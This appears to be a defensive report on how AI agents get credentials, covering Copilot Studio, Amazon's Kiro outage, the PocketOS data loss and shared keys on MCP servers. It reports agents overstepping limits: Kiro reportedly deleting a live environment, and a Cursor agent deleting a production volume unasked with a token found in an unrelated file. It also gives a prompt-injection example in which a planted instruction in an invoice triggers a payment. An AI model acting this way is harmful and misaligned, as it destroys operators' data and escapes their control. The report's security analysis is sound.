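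To act under its own name, an agent needs its own permissions in the system it uses. In Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, an administrator must create a user for the agent and assign it security roles. *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) announced broader "agent accounts" in October, for agents that belong to the organisation and outlast any one person's job. *Agent Governance Is a Team Sport* (Heil, 2026) describes such an agent as having a Microsoft 365 account, a directory profile, a place in the organisation chart and limited access to Teams and Outlook. The feature is in preview.

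As an older workaround, Microsoft lets an author supply a proxy account's credentials instead of personal ones. A payroll department could create a proxy that can only read payslips. Each agent needs its own proxy, because a proxy that several agents share becomes another shared service account.

Separate identities also need their own policies. Microsoft's Conditional Access can refuse a login because of its location or risk, but KBY Technologies notes that a policy for human users doesn't cover agents' user accounts. Applying Conditional Access to agents requires extra licences, and a company without them can see its agents' identities but can't restrict them this way.

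### Weak points in the identity system

In February 2026, the security company Silverfort discovered that someone with an administrator role meant for agent identities could also take control of software accounts that had nothing to do with agents, including powerful ones (*Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*). Microsoft had built agent identities on the same kind of directory object as ordinary software accounts, and the role's limits didn't fully separate the two. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March and finished rolling out a fix on 9 April.

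To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed an account that already held the role, which few organisations had assigned. But about 99% of the customer directories Silverfort examined had at least one privileged software account that an attacker could have targeted, and a little over half already used agent identities.

Blueprints also concentrate risk, and Compass Security (2026) warns that a compromised blueprint may expose every agent identity created from it. Resources can still tell those agents apart in normal use, but anyone who stole the blueprint's credentials could pose as any of them. For Copilot Studio, Microsoft controls the blueprint and states that nobody in a customer's organisation can generate tokens with an agent's identity. A customer's administrator therefore can't leak the credential, but the customer has to rely on Microsoft to protect it.

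### Warnings, a switch and a check on sharing

In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten common mistakes in setting up agents:

- sharing an agent too widely
- letting people use it without signing in
- making risky direct web requests
- letting it send email to recipients chosen by the model or outside the company
- leaving unused agents and connections in place
- using the author's credentials
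- writing passwords or keys into the agent
- adding MCP tools without reviewing them
- giving a model-driven agent no instructions
- keeping agents whose owners have left

These mistakes can easily occur together. In Microsoft's example, a support employee connects a help desk agent to an internal database and lets colleagues use it without signing in. That agent has more than half of the ten problems, and security teams rarely receive a signal when somebody creates one like it. Microsoft based the list on problems its security researchers repeatedly encounter but gives no counts, so the list doesn't show how common it is for agents to run with their author's credentials.

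*The Identity Problem* calls a similar combination the most dangerous "default" in Copilot Studio: an agent whose author has administrator rights, shared across the organisation, with no sign-in required. This combination is dangerous, but calling it a default is misleading. By default, new agents require a sign-in, are shared with nobody and use user authentication for connectors, so an author normally has to change several settings to create this combination.

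Copilot Studio scans each agent before publication and warns the author about any of those three changes. The author can acknowledge the warning and continue, and the scan doesn't run continuously. The author is also the person least likely to object. Duffy remembered accepting an earlier warning that publishing would use the author's credentials, because that was the aim.

Administrators can go further and forbid author credentials altogether, either in one environment (a separate workspace for a company's apps and agents) or in a group of environments. The change applies at once to every agent there, including those already in use. People who start a new conversation have to sign in to the connected services themselves, and background agents that relied on the author's login fail. The restriction is off by default, perhaps because of this disruption, so a company gets no protection from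 it until an administrator learns of the problem and turns the restriction on.

The restriction entered public preview on 3 September 2025, according to Microsoft's release plan, and Microsoft later set general availability for 25 August 2026. Microsoft's *MC1142601* (2025) had originally given 19 September 2025, and on 8 October Microsoft (2025) moved the date to 30 October. Microsoft appears to have missed that date, because its *RM566997* (2026), a roadmap entry from July 2026, still listed the feature as in development, with general availability in August. Companies willing to use a preview could block author credentials almost a year before general availability.

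Microsoft's *RM566873* (2026) describes a newer control that checks an agent when its author publishes or shares it, and prevents sharing if the agent relies on an unsafe identity, such as the author's. Microsoft planned a preview for July 2026 and general availability for September. The check seems better targeted than a blanket ban, because an agent gives nobody else its author's access until a second person can use it.

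Manual review alone is unlikely to keep up with the number of agents. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its system for managing agents from Microsoft and other companies. Microsoft provides security teams with searches that list published agents that use their authors' credentials. These searches can find the payroll agent from its configuration, even though its requests to the payroll system look normal.

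### User credentials or an agent account

An agent that doesn't use its author's login can use either each user's credentials or its own account. Suppose the company has 200 employees, each of whom may read only their own payslip. With user authentication, the payroll system lets the agent retrieve only the payslip of the employee it is talking to. An agent account has to be able to read all 200 payslips to serve everyone, so the payroll system would no longer block the agent from retrieving the other 199 during any employee's conversation.

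The agent could still limit each employee to their own records if its harness took the employee number from the verified sign-in and inserted it into every lookup. If the model chooses the number from the conversation, an employee might persuade it to retrieve someone else's payslip. In both cases, the payroll system relies on the agent for part of its access control.

An agent that runs with a user's credentials is riskier when that user has powerful permissions. If a payroll administrator asks the agent to summarise an email that contains planted instructions, the agent may be able to use the administrator's right to change salaries. If the agent had its own account with read-only access, the payroll system would refuse the change. *The Identity Problem* claims that an agent acting for a user can't have narrower rights than that user, but it also describes a setup in which the agent gets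 only the permissions that the user and the application both have. The agent's author can also leave out the tool that changes salaries. User authentication only limits the agent to what the user may do, so someone still has to narrow its permissions to fit the task.

If the agent has its own account, the logs distinguish its lookups from the administrator's but don't show which of the 200 employees asked. Logs of lookups made with the employee's credentials show who asked, but may not show that the agent was involved. The compound identity that Microsoft's network team uses would identify both the employee and the agent, provided that the payroll system could read both names and apply both sets of limits.

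Until it can, the company could split the work between two agents. One would answer each employee's questions using that employee's credentials, so the payroll system would still control who can read what. The other would check time sheets overnight from its own account, which would have no permission to change pay. It would have no chat window, so employees couldn't use its access.

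## Amazon's Kiro and PocketOS: two failures with credentials not issued to the agent

An employee who builds a Copilot Studio agent lends it a login by choosing a setting. In two incidents that became public in 2026, an agent reportedly deleted part of a live system using credentials that nobody had set up for an agent. At Amazon, a coding agent worked under the role of the engineer using it. At PocketOS, a small software company, an agent used a token it found in a file. The role and the token were both valid, so the receiving systems had no grounds to refuse the requests.

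### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells to customers and uses itself. Four people told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro reportedly decided to delete and rebuild the environment, meaning the whole setup the system ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's February 2026 report.

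In a rebuttal published the same week, Amazon confirmed that AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, had failed in one region, and blamed a misconfigured role. It called the interruption brief, without giving its length, and didn't mention a deletion. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that this was "not an AI autonomy issue" because an engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

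| Point | Financial Times, citing employees and others | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment | User error in setting access controls |
| Permissions | AWS treated AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions | The engineer's role was broader than expected |
| Approval | The engineers needed no second approval, though AWS would normally require one | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
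| Other outages | A second one, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer | None in AWS |
| Importance | "Small but entirely foreseeable" | One service in one region, and no customer enquiries |

On the second outage, AWS later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. The role's excess permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent decided to attempt it. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The permissions would have allowed that, but an engineer can hold an overly broad role for years without deleting a live environment. If AWS gives its tools all of the operator's permissions, any mistake in an engineer's role also applies to the agent.

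It is less clear what happened to Kiro's own request for authorisation. Either the engineer approved the deletion, or somebody had configured Kiro to proceed without asking. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro did not ask. Even if it did, only one person had to approve the deletion, and developers approve nearly all permission prompts.

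### Why a two-person rule can miss the agent

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the review covers access by an agent. Whether the rule would prevent a similar outage depends on those details and on where it takes effect.

A two-person rule is often just a procedure. Engineers know to ask a colleague before they delete anything in production, but the cloud platform doesn't check that they did. An agent that runs under an engineer's role has the same permissions but doesn't have the engineer's habit of asking first.

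Many companies also build the rule into their deployment pipeline, the program that normally carries changes into production, so that it rejects any change a colleague hasn't reviewed. An engineer whose role can also change production directly can bypass this check. An agent using that role may do so simply because it works, even if the engineer would only do so in an emergency. Such a role would explain why the engineers needed no second approval and why Amazon found the role too broad, although neither side has described it that way.

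A company can instead require a colleague to approve the engineer's access for a limited time, which could be what Amazon means by "peer review for production access". The colleague approves a session, as with temporary elevation on Microsoft's network, and may not know that the engineer will hand the session to an agent.

The rule covers agents most reliably if the resource holds each destructive operation until a second person approves it. The resource must also check that the approver is a different person from the requester, not just a different principal.

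| Name on the request | Who can approve | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer, with Kiro using the engineer's role | Any other engineer | 2 |
| Kiro alone | Any engineer, including the one who started Kiro | 1 |
| Kiro on behalf of the engineer, with both names excluded | Any other engineer | 2 |

Giving Kiro its own identity would improve the log but could weaken this rule, because the engineer who started the agent could also approve its request. The resource would need that engineer's name to prevent this.

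Another way to deal with inherited roles is to limit their permissions whenever an agent uses them. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) announced such a limit for the company's data platform in September. An administrator applies it to the whole account or to particular users, and it takes effect only while an agent is active. The agent then gets only the permissions that both the limit and the user's roles allow. With a similar control at AWS, an engineer could have kept the right to delete an environment while Kiro, acting for them, lacked it. However, the control works only if the platform can detect that an agent is active, which may not be possible when the agent runs commands through a person's ordinary login.

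None of this helps when the agent only gives advice. In March 2026, Amazon responded to reports about separate outages in its retail business by saying that one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool had stayed within the "propose" tier, and a person made the change. A second reviewer could still have caught the error. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day programme that required two reviews for changes to about 335 critical retail systems. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both accounts can be true if the reviews applied to all engineers, whether or not they used AI tools.

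### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of the company's data loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written a day later, before anyone had recovered the data. The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, in four steps.

1. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
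2. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one request, containing the token, the delete command and the volume's ID. Railway deleted the production volume, and the backups disappeared with it. This took nine seconds.

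Crane hadn't known that a token made for web domains could delete a database, and says Railway gave no warning when it issued the token. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, largely agrees, saying that the token had the broadest access Railway offers and that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted one of its instructions, which was never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them, and said it had guessed without checking that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to the act. There is better evidence for the rule itself, because Crane says the quoted text is consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's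 own. Read literally, the rule covers only git, the program that tracks versions of code, and not requests to a hosting company. More careful wording might have made the agent less likely to send the request, but the request would still have worked if sent.

Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying a production environment. Here the command was a web request with a volume ID that didn't indicate which environment the volume belonged to. To block it reliably, the harness would have had to look up the ID at Railway or refuse every volume deletion.

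Railway had that information but didn't use it to stop the request. Its API, the interface programs use to send it commands, checked that the token was valid and ran the deletion. According to Abdelwahab, the API treated the request the same way as one from a build script or Railway's command-line tool. It had no confirmation step and no way to tell that an agent was using a token meant for something else.

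On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the missing reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### How the data came back

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed the 30-minute figure, counting from when he and Crane made contact. In Crane's first account, however, Cooper replied on X that such a deletion should be impossible,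 so it isn't clear why the recovery took until Sunday.

The data survived because Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Crane had complained that Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups inside that volume. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion also spread to the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. PocketOS therefore recovered its data from copies that its founder apparently didn't know about, and it needed Railway's staff to restore them.

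Railway's web dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo deleting a volume, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* had warned that deletion through the API was permanent. Within days of the incident, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour window, which *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. According to Railway's support bot in the forum thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, workspace administrators get an email with a link that restores the volume. Until someone uses the link, the volume is effectively frozen, and a service that depends on it stays down. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody reads the email until Monday morning, the window for restoring it has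 closed.

The delay also covers only volume deletion. Wiping a volume empties it without deleting it, and Railway still warned in its August documentation that wiping deletes all the backups. The customer muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after replacing a database volume in May, and was told that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours but a wiped one could not be recovered. An agent with access to the database itself could also delete every record without deleting the volume, and the 48-hour delay wouldn't apply.

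### The same call eleven days earlier

Another Railway customer had already lost production data through the same command. In *Postgress volume lost*, posted on 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported finding two volumes attached to one database and deleting the wrong one while trying to remove the extra. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and that the deletion was permanent. Nobody in the thread mentioned the disaster backups that Railway used for PocketOS less than two weeks later.

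The earlier case supports part of Amazon's argument, since a person can make the same mistake if the system lets them. It also shows how an agent's involvement affects which losses get publicity. The loss on 13 April got one reply on a support forum, while the loss on 24 April, caused by an agent, made national news.

The Kiro outage became known because employees talked to a newspaper, and the PocketOS deletion because the founder posted about it. Nobody knows how many similar failures stayed private, or how many agents worked with the same kind of access and did no damage, so these two cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

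Amazon has said it has seen no compelling evidence that such incidents are more common with AI tools. According to The Register, quoted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, the company has released no data that outsiders could use to check this. The two cases still help identify which safeguards would have interrupted the sequence of events in each.

### Which single change would have been enough

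| Change | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identity | Yes, if it couldn't delete the environment | No, while the agent could read the broad token |
| Narrower credential | Yes, if the engineer's role couldn't delete it either | Yes, if the token covered only domains |
| Approval at the resource | Probably, if a second person had to approve | Probably, if the request went to a person |
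| Reversible deletion | No, but it might have shortened the outage | No, but it would have made recovery much easier |

The Kiro column assumes that the employees' account of the deletion is correct.

A separate identity suits the Kiro case best. The agent got its authority from the engineer's role, so running it under a different role with fewer permissions would have removed that authority. This assumes Kiro couldn't switch back to the engineer's login on the same machine.

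An agent can do anything permitted by any credential it can read. If PocketOS had given the agent its own identity, limited to staging, but left the domain token in a file the agent could read, the agent could still have used that token to delete the production volume.

A rule that grants only what both the user and the agent may do wouldn't have helped either, because it needs each request to identify both. Railway's token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it, and the agent's request would have carried that token and nothing that identified the agent.

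The same problem limits Railway's newer connection for agents. It signs the user in through a browser, issues short-lived tokens and stores none on disk. Abdelwahab claims that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But an agent with that connection and access to the developer's files could still open the file with the old token and call the API directly. In tests, some agents have used other credentials they found after their own failed. PocketOS could have prevented this by deleting the token, or by running the agent in a container without that file.

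A narrower token would have protected the data even if the agent could read the file, but it's doubtful that Railway offered one narrow enough. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Railway replied that narrower types existed, and its *Public API* lists them.

| Credential | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace |
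| Workspace token | One workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project |
| OAuth token | What the user agrees to share with an outside application |

Railway is right that its tokens can be restricted by environment, so a project token for staging should have failed against a production volume. But as Crane says, they can't be restricted by operation. If the token was for managing the domains of live services, the narrowest suitable type would have been a project token for production, and nothing in Railway's list stops such a token from also deleting a production volume. A narrower type would have protected the account's other projects and environments, but probably not the database that PocketOS lost.

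That gap remained months later. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer, dimau, asked for a read-only token so that an agent couldn't damage production. The accepted answer was that Railway had none, and that dimau could use Railway's agent connection and instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. PocketOS already had written rules of that kind. Railway does offer "viewer" access to selected projects through OAuth, so a customer can restrict an agent that connects that way, but a token from the dashboard still has no such setting.

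Requiring approval at the resource could have helped in both cases, depending on who had to give it. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message or an email. An agent can look up a name and type it, so that step wouldn't stop one that kept trying to delete the volume. It might have stopped this one if the confirmation had stated that the volume held production data, because the agent apparently believed it was deleting something in staging. A message to Crane's phone would have reached someone who knew the company depended on the volume. People rarely delete production volumes, so such messages shouldn't tire them as dozens of routine prompts do.

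Build scripts make an approval requirement harder to introduce. Abdelwahab notes that automated pipelines have long relied on Railway's API running a command as soon as it arrives. A script that deletes temporary volumes at night would stall if it had to wait for a person to approve each deletion. Railway could require approval only in production, but it would then depend on customers to label their environments correctly.

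Reversible deletion avoids the wait because the request succeeds and the provider keeps the data for a while. It doesn't depend on who is asking or why, so it works even if an agent, a script and a person all share one token. It would have helped antjanlaban as much as Crane. AWS's *Recover deleted EBS volumes, EBS snapshots, and EBS-backed AMIs with Recycle Bin* describes a comparable storage feature that lets customers restore deleted volumes until a retention period ends. Reversible deletion doesn't stop an agent from using a broad token to copy data or send it elsewhere. It might not have helped much with Kiro either, because the reported harm was lost time, not lost data, and an environment includes more than storage.

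Amazon could have made any of these changes, since it ran both the agent and the cloud service. PocketOS depended on Railway to require approval at the API, make deletion reversible and provide a token limited to domains. On its own, PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a copy of its database with another provider.

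## MCP tool servers: how often agents share keys, and what a gateway can restore

At PocketOS, an agent found a powerful token in a file. Many companies deliberately put such tokens into small programs that use them on agents' behalf, and one token may then serve every agent that connects. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for these programs. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits, although automated builds presumably account for many of them.

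### One key for every caller

An MCP server offers agents a list of tools, such as "list invoices" or "pay invoice" for an accounting system. An MCP client in the agent's harness sends the server the model's choice of tool and the values to use. The server turns this call into a request to the accounting system and returns the answer. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) explains that different assistants can reuse the same server, so nobody has to build a new connection for each one.

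A harness can start a local server on the user's machine, where the server normally reads its key from environment variables. A remote server runs on a network, and many agents can connect to it at once.

Either way, the accounting system receives its requests from the server. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, point out that the resource therefore decides based on the server's identity and can't tell which agent made the call. Only the server can tell agents apart, and the researchers found that some servers don't check callers at all. Many obtain authorisation once, store it and use it for every later call, whoever makes it. A smaller number tie the authorisation to one caller and request new authorisation when another connects.

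Suppose the bookkeeper's firm runs a remote MCP server that doesn't check who is calling it. The server holds the key to a service account that can list and pay invoices. The firm wants the reporting agent only to read invoices, and the payments agent to pay an invoice only after the bookkeeper approves it.

1. Both agents ask the server for its tools, and both receive the full list.
2. The payments agent calls the payment tool for invoice 118. Its harness holds the call until the bookkeeper approves.
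3. The reporting agent reads invoice 119, which contains a planted instruction to pay it at once, and calls the same tool. Its harness has no rule about payments, because nobody expected the agent to make any.
4. The server adds the service account's key to both calls and forwards them.
5. The accounting system confirms that the key is valid and that the account may pay, so it pays both invoices.

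The requests that reached the accounting system differed only in time and invoice number. The approval tier existed only in the payments agent's harness, and the read-only tier only in the firm's policy. A deny rule in the reporting agent's harness would have stopped the second payment, but it would have restricted only that agent.

The outcome could be the same if the server started without a key. The bookkeeper might sign in once through the payments agent, and the server might store that login and use it for the reporting agent's calls too. Huang and colleagues stress that this can happen without a stolen credential or a flaw in the accounting system.

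Running local servers doesn't necessarily help. Each harness starts its own copy, but if the firm pastes the same key into both configurations, the accounting system still can't tell the agents apart.

### What the scans counted

Several studies have measured how MCP servers handle credentials. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, and Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, looked for live servers on the public internet. Padilla also tested how the servers behaved. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, and Huang and colleagues examined open-source projects. Huang and colleagues analysed the servers' code and ran some of them.

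| Study | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | How callers prove who they are to the server | 40.55% no authentication, 29.00% static keys, 30.45% OAuth |
| Padilla | 414 live remote servers | The same | 91.8% without OAuth |
| Skverer | 5,205 open-source projects | Which credentials the server uses for the service behind it | 53% static keys, 8.5% OAuth |
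| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 servers | Whether the server ties authorisation to the caller | 46.4% missing, cached or reused |

An MCP connection has two links, one from the agent to the server and one from the server to the service behind it. Zhou and colleagues measured the first link, and Skverer measured the second. Their OAuth shares of 30.45% and 8.5% don't contradict each other, because a server can require OAuth from its callers and still use a static key for an accounting system behind it.

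Zhou and colleagues used two search engines that index devices on the internet to find 28,715 candidate servers, and kept the 7,973 that responded correctly to an MCP greeting. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that all but one were real MCP servers. Many of the open servers may be harmless, since most of those the team sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 internal customer records. The scan couldn't reach servers inside company networks, where a firm would normally put the server for its accounting system.

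Padilla's 91.8% counts every server without OAuth, including those that require a static key. The equivalent figure in Zhou and colleagues' larger study is 69.55% (40.55% plus 29.00%). The remaining gap may come from which servers Padilla could test. Padilla confirmed 640 servers but audited only 414, of which 380 lacked OAuth. If all 226 unaudited servers used OAuth, the share without it would be 59.4%, and if none did, it would be 94.7%. The 69.55% figure falls within that range. Outsiders can test an open server more easily than one that requires a login, so the audited group probably contained too few OAuth servers.

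The population of servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one run in July 2026, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, so any percentage calculated from this population describes only a brief period.

Skverer's figures are the least direct, because they come from a language model that read each project's README file, the introduction developers write for users, and classified the credentials mentioned there. About 30% of the downloaded projects did not contain a real server. The model couldn't identify the type of credential in 26.4% of cases, and static keys account for about 86% of the rest. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential management for agents and released a tool for protecting static keys alongside the study.

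### A static key may have only one user

The type of credential doesn't determine how many agents use it. A firm could give its reporting agent and its payments agent separate static keys, and the accounting system could then apply different limits to each. Zhou and colleagues note that static keys are common where a server has a single user. But a server can also sign in to the accounting system once through OAuth, as one account, and use that token for every agent.

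Static keys also persist because many MCP tools connect to services that don't support OAuth, so the tools ask users for a key instead, as Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains. The MCP server's developers can't add OAuth support to those services themselves.

If a server has no authentication but holds a key, everyone who can reach it shares that key, and the server has no reliable way to give callers different permissions. Some servers without authentication, such as one that only converts currencies, hold no key, so their callers have none to share.

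Of the four studies, Huang and colleagues' comes closest to measuring sharing, because it checked whether a second caller could use authorisation that the first had obtained. It found insecure handling in 2,846 servers, including popular ones, and in 52% of servers meant for developers. But the 46.4% figure combines servers that never check authorisation with servers that check it once and reuse the result. It also shows only that sharing is possible, since a developer who runs such a server on a laptop for one agent has no second caller unless another program on the laptop finds the server.

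### What companies report

Surveys include direct questions about sharing, but the answers depend on what employees know. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association. Respondents were asked how an agent's identity normally appears when it acts, and they could choose several answers.

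| Identity | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

Because respondents could choose both answers, the share of organisations where agents use a shared account or a person's identity is between 43% and 74%. It is 43% if everyone who chose a person's identity also chose a shared account, and 74% if nobody chose both.

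In the same survey, the alliance also asked what typically determines an agent's access. Only 11% chose a shared or generic account, while 23% chose the permissions of the person making the request and 18% chose the agent's own permissions. Many companies may therefore use shared accounts for some agents but not as the normal arrangement.

The report's claim that most agents borrow an identity goes beyond these data, because the survey counted organisations. A company with one agent on a shared account counts the same as a company with five hundred. The alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), also overstates a result by reporting that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's. In Baron's report, 32% can tell them apart "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, presumably including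 people who chose a milder positive answer. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it.

Aembit, which sells identity and access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Strata, another identity company, reports similar figures from a separate survey, in which 44% used static keys for agents and 35% used shared service accounts. Otsuka and colleagues' figure for shared keys, 45.6%, is also close, but the surveys may share a bias that their agreement doesn't remove.

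1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering employees at large US companies in late May and early June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that agents at about four in ten organisations could reach data they weren't approved to access. 1Password is itself building a product that ties each credential to a particular agent and to the person who authorised it.

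The 1Password figure measures excess access, and a shared key is only one possible cause, since an agent with its own account can also have too many permissions. Some respondents may not have known what their agents could reach. In Baron's survey, a third didn't know how often their organisations changed agents' credentials.

The surveys are good evidence that sharing is common enough for many security employees to know about it. To find out how many agents share a credential, an auditor would have to list all of a company's credentials and count the agents that use each one.

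### What MCP requires of tokens

MCP's rules limit which tokens a server may accept, but they don't prohibit a shared key behind the server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), whose current version dates from July, makes authorisation optional. Web-based servers that support it should follow the protocol's OAuth rules. Local servers that communicate directly with the harness should take credentials from their environment instead.

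The OAuth rules apply separately to each link. When the reporting agent's client requests a token, it must name the MCP server the token is for. The server must reject any token that wasn't meant for it, and it must not forward the agent's token to the accounting system. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that uses OAuth for a service behind it needs a separate token from that service's own authorisation system.

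The ban on forwarding tokens helps protect the record of who did what. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an MCP server may be unable to tell clients apart if they use tokens meant for another service. The other service's log may then attribute requests to the wrong source. Forwarding could also let a client bypass limits the server is supposed to apply.

But the rules don't specify whose account the second token must represent. An MCP server can identify each agent, reject every token meant for another server, and then use one service account for all the agents. This follows the rules on accepting and forwarding tokens, but the accounting system still receives every agent's requests from the same account.

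The rules do support tiers on the first link. If the reporting agent's token permits only reading, the server can refuse a payment and specify the scope (the list of permitted actions) that the call needs. The client can then request a token with more permissions. MCP recommends that this request include the client's existing scopes so that it doesn't lose them. But permissions can accumulate during a long task. An agent that needed to write once may keep that permission during later steps that only require reading, until the token expires or someone revokes it.

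Under the July version, clients should also identify themselves by name and version number on each request, according to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026). The client supplies these details itself, so any program can use the name "reporting-agent". They can help an engineer read a log, but they are no basis for granting permissions.

### How a gateway separates the agents again

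If the accounting system can't distinguish its callers, the firm can put a gateway in front of it. The gateway is a program that distinguishes the callers, holds the shared key and decides which calls may use it. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes one that serves dozens of MCP servers in a large company. Before the gateway, some teams had set up their own authentication and others had none. It was hard to find out who had used which tool, and removing a departing employee's access meant contacting every team.

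Their gateway handles a user's request to a service account in this order:

1. The user signs in through the company's normal login. The gateway keeps the resulting token and gives the client a session reference.
2. The client sends this reference with each tool call, and the gateway looks up the user.
3. The gateway checks whether this user may use the service account.
4. Only if the answer is yes does it attach the account's credential and forward the call.

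An automated job signs in with its own machine credentials instead, and the gateway attaches a key that administrators stored in advance. The client does not receive the service account's key in either case.

An agent either has permission to use a service account or it doesn't, so a firm that wants tiers must also check which operation the agent is requesting. The bookkeeper's gateway could let the reporting agent list invoices but not make payments, and hold the payments agent's calls for approval.

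| | Reporting agent pays invoice 119 | Payments agent pays invoice 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's decision | Refuse | Wait for approval |
| Does the gateway attach the key? | No | Yes, once the bookkeeper approves |
| Gateway's log | Refused attempt by the reporting agent | Payment by the payments agent, with the approver's name |
| Accounting system's log | Nothing | Payment by the service account |

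The gateway also lets the firm block only the reporting agent without changing the shared key, so payments continue.

MCP's July version makes part of this easier. Web requests now carry the tool's name in a header, a label outside the main message, so a gateway can apply a rule about the payment tool without reading the message. The header doesn't contain the amount or the recipient, so a gateway that allows payments only up to $500 still has to read the full call. Something also has to check that the tool name in the header matches the one in the message, or an agent could label a payment as a lookup.

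The new version also lets a server pause a tool call and ask for confirmation. The answer comes back through the client, so the server can't verify that a person gave it. For payments, it would be better for the gateway to contact the bookkeeper through a separate channel.

### When the gateway's limits hold

A gateway can enforce these limits only if agents have no other way to use the key. When the firm moves the key into the gateway, old copies may remain in configuration files and still work. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. The firm should therefore create a new key for the gateway and revoke the old one. It should also keep the new key off the agent's machine. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief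 technology officer of KloudStax, argues that putting a vault on the agent's own host only moves the secret.

An agent could also bypass the gateway by calling the MCP server directly. In Kumar and colleagues' design, most servers check that each call carries a token issued by the gateway. Some low-sensitivity monitoring servers require no credential, so anyone who reaches them directly can use them without leaving a record at the gateway.

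Each agent also needs its own identity at the gateway. If the reporting and payments agents sign in with the same machine account, the gateway can't distinguish them any more than the accounting system can. A user's login doesn't distinguish them either if the bookkeeper runs both. Kumar and colleagues' log records the person and the account when a user makes a request to a service account. To record the agent as well, the gateway needs a token that names both the agent and the user, which OAuth's token exchange can provide.

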